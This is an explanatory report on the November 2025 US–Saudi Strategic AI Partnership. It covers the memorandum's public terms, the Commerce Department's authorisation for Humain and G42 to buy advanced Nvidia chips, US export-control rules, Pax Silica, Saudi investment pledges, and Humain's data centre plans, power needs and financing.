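# The US–Saudi Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership of November 2025

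## What did the United States and Saudi Arabia sign, and what led to it?

The US–Saudi Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership is a memorandum between the two governments on advanced computer chips, data centres and investment. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed it in Washington in November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's first visit to the city since 2018. The crown prince is also prime minister and in practice governs the kingdom.

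Sources differ on whether the AI agreement was signed on 18 or 19 November. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the visit, issued on the 18th, lists an "AI Memorandum of Understanding" among that day's agreements, and Saudi Gazette's *Strategic AI partnership to leverage US tech ecosystem* also reports that the ministers signed on Tuesday the 18th. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025) gives the date as Wednesday the 19th, which is the date on the State Department's *Joint Statement* (2025). In *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation*, an analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, Robert Mogielnicki describes a memorandum on the 18th and a partnership the next day, as if they were separate documents. They are probably the same document, since the House Republican Policy Committee's summary of everything agreed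 during the visit, *Strengthening the U.S. – Saudi Arabia Partnership*, lists only one AI agreement.

### Chips, electricity and export licences

Companies train and run AI models on AI chips (also called GPUs or accelerators), which are processors that do many calculations at once. A large data centre holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The chips use so much electricity that the industry describes the size of data centres in terms of power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Five gigawatts, the planned size of an AI campus in the United Arab Emirates, would power all of Chicago with some to spare, according to *The pomp, circumstance, benefits, and costs of the trillion-dollar US-Saudi Investment Summit* (Bronson, 2025).

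Data centres need capital, energy and land, and Saudi Arabia has plenty of each. The kingdom also had a domestic reason to want data centres, because Vision 2030, its plan to diversify the economy away from oil, had been struggling. Some of the plan's best-known building projects, such as the new city of Neom, had run into serious problems. Bronson saw AI as a new focus for the plan that happened to match what the Trump administration wanted.

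Saudi Arabia could not supply the chips itself. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most advanced ones, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US president the power to restrict exports of goods with both commercial and military uses. A Saudi buyer therefore needs an export licence, which is US government permission to send a controlled item to a named buyer abroad, often with conditions attached. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules.

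### From Riyadh in May to Washington in November

Humain, a company Saudi Arabia launched in May 2025 to build data centres and develop AI, would do most of the buying. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns Humain, and the crown prince chairs the fund, so a licence for Humain is in effect a licence for the Saudi state.

Trump visited Riyadh the same month. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on that trip announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States. Some of the deals included in that commitment concerned AI. DataVolt, a Saudi data centre company, planned to invest $20 billion in AI data centres and energy infrastructure in the United States, and companies including Google, Oracle and the chip designer AMD committed $80 billion to technology in both countries. During the visit, Nvidia and AMD also announced their first chip sales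 to Humain.

Mogielnicki wrote that the AI agreements from May had advanced more slowly than people expected, and that observers blamed China's role in the region and resistance inside the US bureaucracy, among other things. In October 2025 there were reports that Washington had approved chip exports to American customers operating in the United Arab Emirates, but few details became public.

Chips were a priority for the crown prince when he visited the White House. He told reporters that Saudi Arabia would spend $50 billion on semiconductors "in the short term", according to Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025), and Trump said that his administration was working on the licences. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, had already called for leadership in AI diplomacy abroad and faster building at home, and Bronson read the November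 agreements as an early step in carrying it out.

### The public terms

Most of what the public knows about the partnership's content comes from the four-paragraph joint statement. Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement* carried almost the same words, so both governments appear to have agreed on the text in advance. The ministers named five areas of cooperation.

The first item on the list is "the supply of advanced semiconductors", which was the part Gulf governments cared about most. The US government does not make or sell AI chips, so it can only permit their export, and the statement contains no promise of any particular licence.

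The ministers pointed to health, education, energy, mining and transportation as industries in which Saudi and American companies could work together to develop AI applications, but they named no project or company.

The passage on infrastructure refers to Saudi Arabia's land, energy resources and location, and to "AI technology clusters" that would serve local, regional and global demand for AI and cloud computing. Data centres in the kingdom would therefore serve foreign customers as well as Saudi ones. Foreign customers would buy remote access, using the chips over a network without ever holding them, so security would depend on controlling who uses the chips as well as where they are.

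The statement does not define "building national capabilities", but Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia secures access to cutting-edge American AI systems under strategic agreement* (2025) gives some idea of how the Saudi side understood it. The article divides the partnership into three pillars: more advanced GPUs in Saudi Arabia, faster construction of AI infrastructure and very large data centres, and joint research and knowledge transfer between American and Saudi institutions. The ministers probably meant the third pillar when they referred to capabilities.

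The last area is "high-value investments between the two countries". The wording covers investment in either direction and includes no sum. The crown prince made his pledge of almost $1 trillion separately.

The White House described the terms differently. According to the one sentence on them in its fact sheet, Saudi Arabia gets "access to world-leading American systems", and the memorandum is also meant to protect US technology from "foreign influence". "Systems" could mean chips, AI models, cloud services or all of them. Neither the joint statement nor the Saudi Gazette's three pillars include protecting US technology, and the fact sheet does not mention knowledge transfer. These are press documents, and each government was addressing its own public, so the differences do not prove that the two sides disagreed. However, the only security commitment known to the public comes from a clause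 in the American fact sheet.

### What the documents leave out

Neither the joint statement nor the fact sheet includes a number of chips, a timetable, a budget or a named data centre. Neither covers who would check where the chips are, what would happen if some went missing, or which customers Saudi data centres would have to turn away. They also contain nothing on AI safety, such as model testing or forbidden uses. When Washington Technology asked for more details, the White House replied that none were available. Bronson noted a week later that officials had said very little about the export controls that would keep China from sensitive technology.

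The Commerce Department separately set firmer terms, authorising Humain and the Abu Dhabi company G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Mogielnicki asked whether the two governments had also privately agreed on a longer schedule of exports, or whether Washington had kept the first allotment small to preserve leverage. The public wording is consistent with either possibility.

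The full text might settle some of this, and US law should have led to its disclosure. The Case-Zablocki Act requires the secretary of state to send Congress each month the texts of international agreements signed the month before. A 2022 amendment extended this duty to "qualifying non-binding instruments". *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that an instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary about it. In April 2025 the ranking member of the Senate committee used the second provision to request the texts of US arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the State Department provided them.

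The memorandum seems to pass the first test easily, since both foreign ministers called it historic. If so, Congress was due to receive it in December 2025. The department must also publish such texts at least every 120 days, so publication was due by about March 2026 if the memorandum took effect on signature. Exceptions include classified material and instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The department releases the texts in downloadable files, sorted by month. It is unclear whether one of those files contains the AI memorandum, and the press coverage of November 2025 quotes only the official summaries.

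The memorandum is almost certainly not binding, though only its text could confirm this. Governments usually choose the title "memorandum of understanding" when they want to record a shared intention without creating legal duties. The public wording fits that purpose, using "encompasses" and "will contribute" but never "shall". By contrast, the Congressional Research Service counts a US agreement with Saudi Arabia on motor vehicle safety standards among binding international agreements, with a legal authority cited for it. If the AI memorandum is non-binding, either government can drop it without breaking international law, and BIS remains free to refuse any licence. Saudi Arabia's access to chips then depends on the policy of the US administration in office.

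### The rest of the package

AI was one part of a broad set of agreements, and defence drew more public attention. Trump and the crown prince signed a Strategic Defense Agreement, which the White House says makes it easier for American defence companies to operate in the kingdom and secures Saudi money to offset US costs. Trump also approved future deliveries of F-35 fighter jets, and Saudi Arabia agreed to buy nearly 300 American tanks. Arab Center Washington DC's *Washington Policy Weekly* (2025) reported an objection from Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, that a security agreement without Senate approval would be non-binding and "easily reversed" by a later administration. Much the same objection could apply to the AI memorandum.

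At a dinner on 18 November, Trump announced that Saudi Arabia would become a major non-NATO ally. The status brings benefits in arms trade and military research, such as priority for surplus US equipment and the right to bid on some Pentagon maintenance contracts. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explained that the president must notify Congress in writing at least 30 days before conferring the status, so the announcement alone did not confer it. The formal designation appeared in the Federal Register on 23 January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Saudi Arabia Named Major Non-NATO Ally for Defense Ties* (2026).

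Two other agreements relate more directly to AI because they cover the materials and power it needs. One is a framework on critical minerals, which came with a plan for a rare earth refinery in Saudi Arabia. The Pentagon and the American company MP Materials are to hold 49% of the venture, and the Saudi state mining company Maaden is to hold the rest.

The two energy ministers also signed a declaration that negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation were complete. This led to a full agreement, which US law requires before American companies can export reactors and fuel. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed it on 20 July 2026, and Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, the Saudi energy minister, signed it two days later. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, explained that arms control specialists were uneasy because the agreement leaves open a path to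 uranium enrichment in the kingdom after a two-year study and does not require the more intrusive international inspections that Washington has usually sought. Trump then said that the agreement depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel, although the text contains no such condition. On 1 December 2026, Zengerle (2026), in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, reported that the Senate would vote within days on a resolution to block the agreement, but that the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), dated 3 December, AGSI expected the agreement to come into force later that month.

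### The pledge of almost $1 trillion

During the November visit, the crown prince raised the $600 billion commitment from May to what the White House called "almost $1 trillion". Neither figure measures only investment in the United States. The May fact sheet lists deals worth about $283 billion, less than half of the $600 billion. About $163 billion of that is Saudi purchases from American companies: nearly $142 billion of arms, plus gas turbines, Boeing aircraft and construction services. These purchases may well support American jobs, but they are Saudi imports, not investments in the United States. The $80 billion from the technology companies would be spent in both countries, and much of it would come from American firms.

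The November fact sheet has no comparable list for the extra $400 billion and sets no deadline for the money. Bronson wrote that experts struggled to reproduce the arithmetic. On 19 November, companies signed deals worth about $270 billion at the US–Saudi Investment Forum, by the Arab Center's count. A prominent item was again a purchase, a plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for Humain. *With $575bn in Deals, the Saudi–US Axis Positions Itself* (Imam, 2025) uses a total more than twice as large. Because the totals differ so much, it is safer to treat the pledge as a political target than as a sum of contracts.

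Saudi Arabia's pledge of almost $1 trillion looks out of reach as new investment within a few years, though it might be reachable over several decades or under a generous definition that counts arms and imports. The White House put Saudi direct investment in the United States at $9.5 billion in 2023, about a hundredth of the pledge. The PIF, which would have to provide much of the money, managed $906 billion at the end of 2025, less than the pledge itself. AGSI's *Evaluating the PIF’s Financial Performance and New Strategic Direction* (2026), by the economist Tim Callen, does not estimate what the pledge would cost, but it reports that the fund's assets fell by 1% in 2025, that the large government transfers behind its growth have dried up, and that it increasingly borrows to make new investments. Callen adds that the war between Iran and the US and Israel, and Houthi attacks on the kingdom,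 have made the outlook more uncertain. *Saudi economy redraws ambitions* (Hancock, 2026) described a country turning to domestic needs after a decade of very large investments.

Evidence of actual spending by late 2026 is patchy and mixed. The PIF cut its holdings of US-listed shares from $27 billion to $13 billion during 2025, although it may have moved some of them to companies it owns. The Saudi central bank's disclosed US shares and funds, by contrast, rose by 61% in the second quarter of 2026, to $7.63 billion, according to Arab News' *AI drives expansion of Saudi Central Bank's US equity portfolio* (2026). The increase came from buying more shares as well as from higher prices. That total is still under 1% of the pledge.

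Some of the larger announcements of 2026 concern American money for Saudi projects. In July the PIF signed a memorandum with the Export-Import Bank of the United States for up to $15 billion in long-term credit, which the fund's portfolio companies can use to buy American goods and services, according to Arab News' *PIF signs $15bn financing deal with US EXIM to support strategic projects* (2026). In October the Saudi investment minister, Fahad Al-Saif, met the US-Saudi Business Council to discuss how to turn investment opportunities into projects. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia, US discuss turning investment opportunities into projects* (2026) reported that licences for American investment in Saudi Arabia rose from 371 in 2025 to about 530 in 2026.

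## Which chips was Saudi Arabia allowed to buy, and on what conditions?

On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department gave Humain permission to buy advanced AI chips, up to a fixed limit and on security conditions that the department has not published.

### The licence rules before November 2025

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, which determine what exporters can send them without a licence. Group D:5 is for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and D:4 is for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were in D:4. When the Biden administration widened its chip controls in 2023, it extended them to D:4, partly because it feared China would obtain chips through third countries. From then on, any sale of advanced AI chips to a Saudi buyer needed a licence.

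In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers, with Saudi Arabia in the middle one. Tom's Hardware gives the limits for that tier in Nvidia H100s, an older chip. A buyer could import up to 1,700 without a licence. Companies without special approval could together buy 50,000 per country, or 100,000 if the country's government reached an agreement with Washington. A company that met strict security requirements could qualify for up to 320,000.

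These limits never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, as Trump began his Gulf trip, BIS announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The withdrawal removed the caps, but Saudi buyers still needed a licence under the older requirement for D:4 countries. Approvals came slowly, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

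The rescission is legally unfinished. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury took this to mean that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. Another firm, Miller & Chevalier (2026), noted in August that BIS had still not removed the rule from the federal code. This makes little difference to Saudi Arabia as long as BIS keeps to its policy, but a later administration could in principle start enforcing the caps without writing a new rule.

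BIS does enforce the part of the rule that covers Chinese companies. It confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going, including to a data centre in Saudi Arabia.

### The authorisation of 19 November 2025

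The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gives Humain and G42 approval to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". This could mean a joint total, but Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported 35,000 for each company.

Bloomberg also described the limit as an amount of computing power, which explains the word "equivalent". Humain can buy chips from Nvidia, AMD or another American maker, and all of them count towards the same total. If it chooses slower chips, it can buy more than 35,000.

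Commerce did not give a conversion rate. It may have used "total processing performance", which US export rules already use to rate chips. This is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips with the same rating can still differ in memory and in how well they work together in large groups, and both matter for training big models, so the choice of measure could favour one maker over another.

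It is also unclear whether the figure of 35,000 GB300s counts modules or processors. Each Nvidia GB300 module combines two Blackwell AI processors with one general-purpose processor, so the total could be either 35,000 or 70,000 AI processors. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that 1 GW of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 70 MW. Just Security put the figure at 100 MW.

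By either estimate, this is a small part of what the two companies wanted. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had announced a plan for 600,000 over three years. A single GB300 processor is more than twice as fast as an H100, so Humain's share is equivalent to at least 70,000 H100s. That is more than the 50,000 that the old Diffusion Rule would have allowed all unapproved buyers in Saudi Arabia combined, but less than the 320,000 it would have allowed a company that met the strict requirements.

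The authorisation is separate from the memorandum, which is only a political framework. It is a decision under US export law about two named companies, and it allows the chips to be exported. Commerce said the approvals "follow" the partnership agreements with both countries, which describes the order of events and the politics behind them, but it did not present either agreement as the legal basis.

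The unpublished text may contain a closer link. AllMind AI's *US Plans to Approve Sale of Chips to Saudi AI Venture Humain*, an automated summary of a press report from just before the signing, describes an agreement under which Washington would look favourably on a negotiated volume of licence applications. This is weak evidence for a private agreement on future exports, with the 35,000 chips as a first instalment.

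### What is known of the security conditions

Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and assigned BIS to monitor compliance. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported on the day of the announcement that BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about the requirements. The department therefore seems to have announced the approvals before settling all the details.

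It has not published the requirements since, and the Export Control Reform Act generally requires it to keep information from licence applications confidential. Outsiders therefore do not know what Humain must report, how often BIS inspects its data centres or when the authorisation expires.

Humain's licences probably limit China's ability to use the company's data centres remotely. Export licences for the UAE included such limits, according to Just Security, and Commerce approved Humain and the UAE's G42 in the same statement and described their conditions in the same words. G42 has disclosed some of its own safeguards. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) describes a security system that incorporates US government cybersecurity standards, and a February 2026 proposal to track continuously where G42's American chips are, who controls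 them and what they are used for. It is unclear whether BIS expects anything like this from Humain.

In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, Mohammed Soliman, who supports the sales, urged Commerce to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data centre operators would know what to build. He also wanted a defined period between approval and delivery, because AI chips lose much of their value once the next generation appears. Just Security reported that Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, which suggests that it had convinced BIS within weeks that it met the conditions for that shipment.

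### Where the authorisation fits in US policy

Whereas the Biden administration had tried to set limits for every country in advance, the Trump administration prefers to promote exports and negotiate terms with each government. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for selling allies the whole American AI "stack" (chips, models, software and applications) to keep them from turning to Chinese suppliers. The same month, Trump ordered the creation of an export programme for such packages. The Commerce Department cited the plan when it approved the Gulf sales, and promised to keep supporting exports of the American stack to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and other partners.

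The programme took longer to start. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) dates the invitation for proposals from groups of American companies to 16 March 2026. The programme offers exporters government support but does not replace the licence, so a package for Saudi Arabia that contained advanced chips would still need BIS approval.

Commerce also drafted a general rule to replace the Diffusion Rule and sent it for White House review on 26 February 2026. Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that it would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. According to Tom's Hardware, orders above 1,000 GB300s would have needed preliminary authorisation before BIS could issue a licence. Industry objected, and a source quoted in Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the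 White House* (2026) called the draft "diffusion 2.0". Commerce replied that it had advanced exports through its "historic Middle East agreements" and that officials were discussing how to formalise that approach. It withdrew the draft on 13 March.

There is no general rule, so the deals with Saudi Arabia and the UAE remain the closest thing to a model. Axios observed that Trump sees chip exports as leverage in talks with other countries and will probably want to keep some control over how many chips each country gets. This helps a government on good terms with the White House, but it also means that Saudi Arabia has no published standard it could meet to qualify for more chips.

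### Saudi Arabia and Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of states launched in Washington in December 2025. It aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Members sign a declaration, but joining does not give them a right to chips. EnterpriseAM, a regional business publication, expected members to get closer coordination on approvals and clearer rules for hosting advanced computing. Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration's Pax Silica agreement* (2026) described the group as part of a strategy to push allies to stop working with countries like China, an aim that is awkward for Gulf states with Chinese partners.

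Qatar signed on 12 January 2026 and the UAE followed within days. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the initiative, said at the time that talks with Saudi Arabia were at an early stage, EnterpriseAM reported. He met the Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, in Riyadh that week to discuss AI, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Communications Minister Meets U.S. Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* (2026).

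Saudi Arabia does not appear to have joined Pax Silica since. The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) did not list it as a member in May. At a summit in June, Helberg announced new members, including Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan and Panama, and put the total at 22. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) did not mention Saudi Arabia among the new members. Bahrain signed the summit's separate statement on AI opportunities, although it was not a member.

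On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) described it as part of Pax Silica, with five proposed working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reported that the UAE, Qatar and Israel signed. Saudi Arabia did not, but neither did most members of Pax Silica, so its absence does not show that talks on joining it had failed.

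### The UAE's new status

In November 2025 Humain and G42 had the same allotment on the same terms, but eight months later they no longer did. The UAE had signed its own AI framework with Washington in May 2025, six months before the Saudi memorandum, and its officials held a first working-group meeting with US agencies in March 2026. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from group D:4 to group A:5, which consists largely of American allies in Europe and Asia.

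The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows Emirati government agencies to import advanced AI chips without a licence. The same applies to G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with their subsidiaries. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or a place on the approved list. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and they must reapply if they have not become US companies by then.

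For G42, the limit of 35,000 chips has therefore lapsed for now, along with the security conditions in its licences. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for the US campaign against Iran and its commitment to preventing diversion. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

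Saudi Arabia received nothing similar. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) noted that no other Middle Eastern state, including Saudi Arabia and Israel, had the UAE's new status. Saudi Arabia's designation as a major non-NATO ally in January had not changed its position under the chip rules. Alswaha met the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios at Davos in January, and Kratsios again in Riyadh in February. The ministry's accounts, such as *Communications Minister Discusses Expanding Cooperation on AI Policy and Technological Innovation* (2026), describe discussions but announce no new access to chips.

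The gap remained in September 2026, when Elizabeth Dent, a former Pentagon director for the Gulf, urged Washington to offer the kingdom a phased path like the UAE's. In *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening* (2026), Dent wrote that the administration should first state a coherent policy on Saudi Arabia, which implies that it had none. She also noted that the UAE has publicly committed to the United States as its primary technology partner, while Saudi companies were still signing deals with Chinese firms such as Tencent Cloud. That difference may partly explain the unequal treatment, along with the UAE's earlier start and its role in the war. Just Security doubted that the imbalance would last and expected Saudi Arabia to seek the same arrangement.

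### Did Humain get more licences in 2026?

There is no known announcement of a second authorisation for Humain. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because BIS does not normally announce individual licences and the November 2025 statement was an exception.

Humain's plans suggest that it has more licences or will soon need them. In October 2026 it announced another 84 MW of Nvidia computing capacity, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the original allotment amounts to 70 to 100 MW, this project could use most or all of it, unless the American customer obtains its own licence. Humain also plans 1 GW with AMD and Cisco by 2030, which would require at least ten times the computing power that Commerce authorised in November 2025.

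## What did Humain plan to build, and how much of it exists?

By December 2026, Humain was running AI systems on AMD and Nvidia chips for customers in Saudi Arabia. It has not published the systems' total capacity, which is probably below 100 MW. Humain and its partners have announced plans for several gigawatts.

### The deals of November 2025

Humain announced most of its large deals at the US–Saudi Investment Forum in Washington. On 19 November 2025, Humain (2025) presented a purchase plan with Nvidia and related agreements with Elon Musk's AI company xAI and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Humain's joint venture with AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco became public the same week.

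| Partner | Announced size | Date | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Up to 600,000 chips over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the United States | November 2025 | Plan |
| xAI | 500 MW or more | November 2025 | Framework agreement |
| AWS | Up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh | November 2025 | Plan |
| AMD and Cisco | 100 MW, rising to 1 GW by 2030 | November 2025 | Planned joint venture |
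| Luma AI, a video-generation startup | 100 MW, with a longer-term goal of 2 GW | November 2025 | Contract for the 100 MW, plan for the rest |
| Qualcomm, a US chip designer | 200 MW | October 2025 | Plan |

Luma AI made the firmest commitment. Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, said that Luma had contracted to buy the entire output of the AMD venture's first 100 MW, according to Reuters' *AMD, Cisco, and Saudi’s Humain launch AI joint venture*. The xAI deal was looser, and Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* called it a framework agreement. Musk told the forum that its first phase would be only 50 MW, as Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported. For the AWS deal, Humain's release refers to 150,000 Nvidia chips, while Amazon included its own Trainium chips in the same total.

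Some of these deals overlap, so adding up the figures would overstate the total. For example, Luma is a customer of the AMD venture. xAI was to be Humain's partner in a first cluster of about 18,000 Nvidia GB300s, which was already part of the Nvidia plans. Even without Nvidia and AWS, the sizes in the table come to 3.7 GW, about twice what Humain said it would build by 2030.

### From chips to megawatts

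A later order shows how much electricity these plans would need. The 84 MW Nvidia expansion of October 2026 is for about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is roughly 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment.

At that rate, the 35,000 chips authorised in November 2025 would need about 110 MW, and the 600,000 chips in the purchases Humain announced with Nvidia would need about 1.9 GW. The authorisation covers about 6% of those purchases.

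The authorisation covers a larger share of the chips bound for Saudi Arabia, because chips that Humain installs in the United States need no export licence. Humain plans a US campus with the American company Global AI, but has not said how it will divide the 600,000 chips between the two countries. If half stayed in the United States, the authorisation would cover about 12% of the rest. That percentage would double again if the limit applies to modules rather than processors.

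Power per chip also varies by generation. The first phase of the October plan provides 14 MW for about 6,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 2.3 kilowatts each. The second provides 70 MW for about 21,000 chips of the next generation, Vera Rubin, or 3.3 kilowatts each. At those rates, 35,000 chips would need between 80 and 120 MW, and 600,000 would need between 1.4 and 2 GW. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so a megawatt should support much more computing in 2030 than it does today.

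### The case for building in Saudi Arabia

Humain says it holds more than 200 plots for possible data centres. The kingdom has cheap gas, which can generate electricity at any hour, and strong sun for solar power. Officials also promise fast permits. The state controls Humain, its lenders and the main electricity company, which should help a favoured project get approved.

Location matters much more for inference, the running of finished AI models for users, than for training, which can run far from any user. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, put the round trip for data between the Gulf and South Asia at 25 to 40 milliseconds, against 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. The Gulf's shorter delay depends on good fibre links and subsea cables.

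Humain has also claimed that its costs are about 30% below those in the United States. Cheap electricity alone could not cut the total cost of AI computing by that much. Soliman put the investment needed for 1 GW at $30–50 billion, or $6–10 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. Running 1 GW all year at an American price of, say, 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $0.7 billion, so even free electricity would save only about a tenth of the total. Most of the money goes on chips, and Saudi buyers have no obvious way to get them for less than American buyers pay. The 30% may be a fair figure for construction or running costs, excluding chips.

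In 2025 Amin told Semafor that Humain had sold out its existing data centres and those under construction. This capacity included a large inference centre that Humain hosts with the American chipmaker Groq and that has users in more than 130 countries. But the capacity sold was small, and filling several gigawatts would be much harder.

### Can Humain reach its targets?

Humain's targets have grown quickly. In May 2025 it planned up to 500 MW of Nvidia systems over five years. By September 2026 its overall target was 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). Two months later, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (Arab News, 2026) gave the 2030 target as 3 GW. The reason for the increase is unclear.

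Saudi Arabia's data centres had a total capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official figures that Hancock cited. The whole country added less than 100 MW a year over that period, while Humain alone would have to add around 400 MW a year to reach even 1.9 GW by the end of 2030.

New substations and transmission lines can take longer to get than chips, and Humain has started paying for them early. In November 2026 it signed two loan agreements with the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reported that the larger loan, up to $373 million, is for grid connections that could serve 1 GW of computing. That is about half of the 1.9 GW target and a third of the newer one. The other loan, up to $293 million, is for chips that would use only about 25 MW.

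Saudi heat makes data centres less efficient because they need more electricity for cooling. Infra asks the projects it finances to aim for a power usage effectiveness of 1.4 or better, meaning a site draws at most 1.4 MW for every megawatt that reaches the computers. Large American operators report averages between 1.1 and 1.2. A Saudi site that just met the target would use roughly a fifth more electricity than those American sites for the same computing, which would cancel some of the benefit of cheap power. If Humain's targets refer to computing load alone, 1.9 GW would require up to 2.7 GW from the grid, and 3 GW up to 4.2 GW.

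Evaporating water removes heat efficiently, but Saudi Arabia has no permanent rivers and gets much of its drinking water from desalination, which takes energy. Closed cooling systems lose far less water but usually need more electricity. Infra's lending criteria, as listed by Nexithon Technologies, include no limit on water use. Without figures from Humain on its cooling designs, it is hard to tell how serious a constraint water will be.

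**Finance.** This looks like the hardest test. At Soliman's $30–50 billion per gigawatt, 1.9 GW would cost $57–95 billion and 3 GW would cost $90–150 billion. Humain has named far smaller sums:

- Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, completed its purchase of a 49% stake in Humain on 1 November 2026, leaving the PIF with 51%. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI and computing assets.
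- The two Infra loans total up to $667 million. They follow a January 2026 framework for up to $1.2 billion, intended to support 250 MW of data centres. Neither side has disclosed how much Humain has drawn.
- Humain hopes to raise a $2.5 billion fund from Saudi and foreign investors for new data centres, Hancock reported.

Together these come to about $5.8 billion, enough for roughly 115 to 190 MW. The PIF's own spending on Humain would add to this, and partners such as AWS will pay for some of their equipment. Humain would still need many times more money, and the PIF wants its companies to rely on it less.

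Humain is therefore preparing to sell shares to the public. Amin said in October 2025 that he aimed to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and in September 2026 he was assembling a team for the listing. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) noted that the offering had no definite timetable or size. Kurt Davis Jr, an adviser at Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that a 2029 listing would come in the middle of construction, with most of the spending still ahead. Soliman saw a second motive, telling Hancock that outside investors would help Humain prepare for an arrangement with Washington like the one that lets the UAE's G42 buy chips without a licence.

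### What Humain had delivered by December 2026

Humain began building data centres in Riyadh and Dammam in 2025. Capacity (2025) reported that Humain expected to open them in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW. It is unclear whether both opened on time or at that size.

The first clear evidence of large new AI systems in service came at the end of August 2026, when Cisco (2026) announced that AMD MI355X chips were live in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers. Neither Cisco's announcement nor Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) gives the size of the system, so it may be only part of the 100 MW promised to Luma. The partners plan to add up to 250 MW, which should start operating in the second half of 2027.

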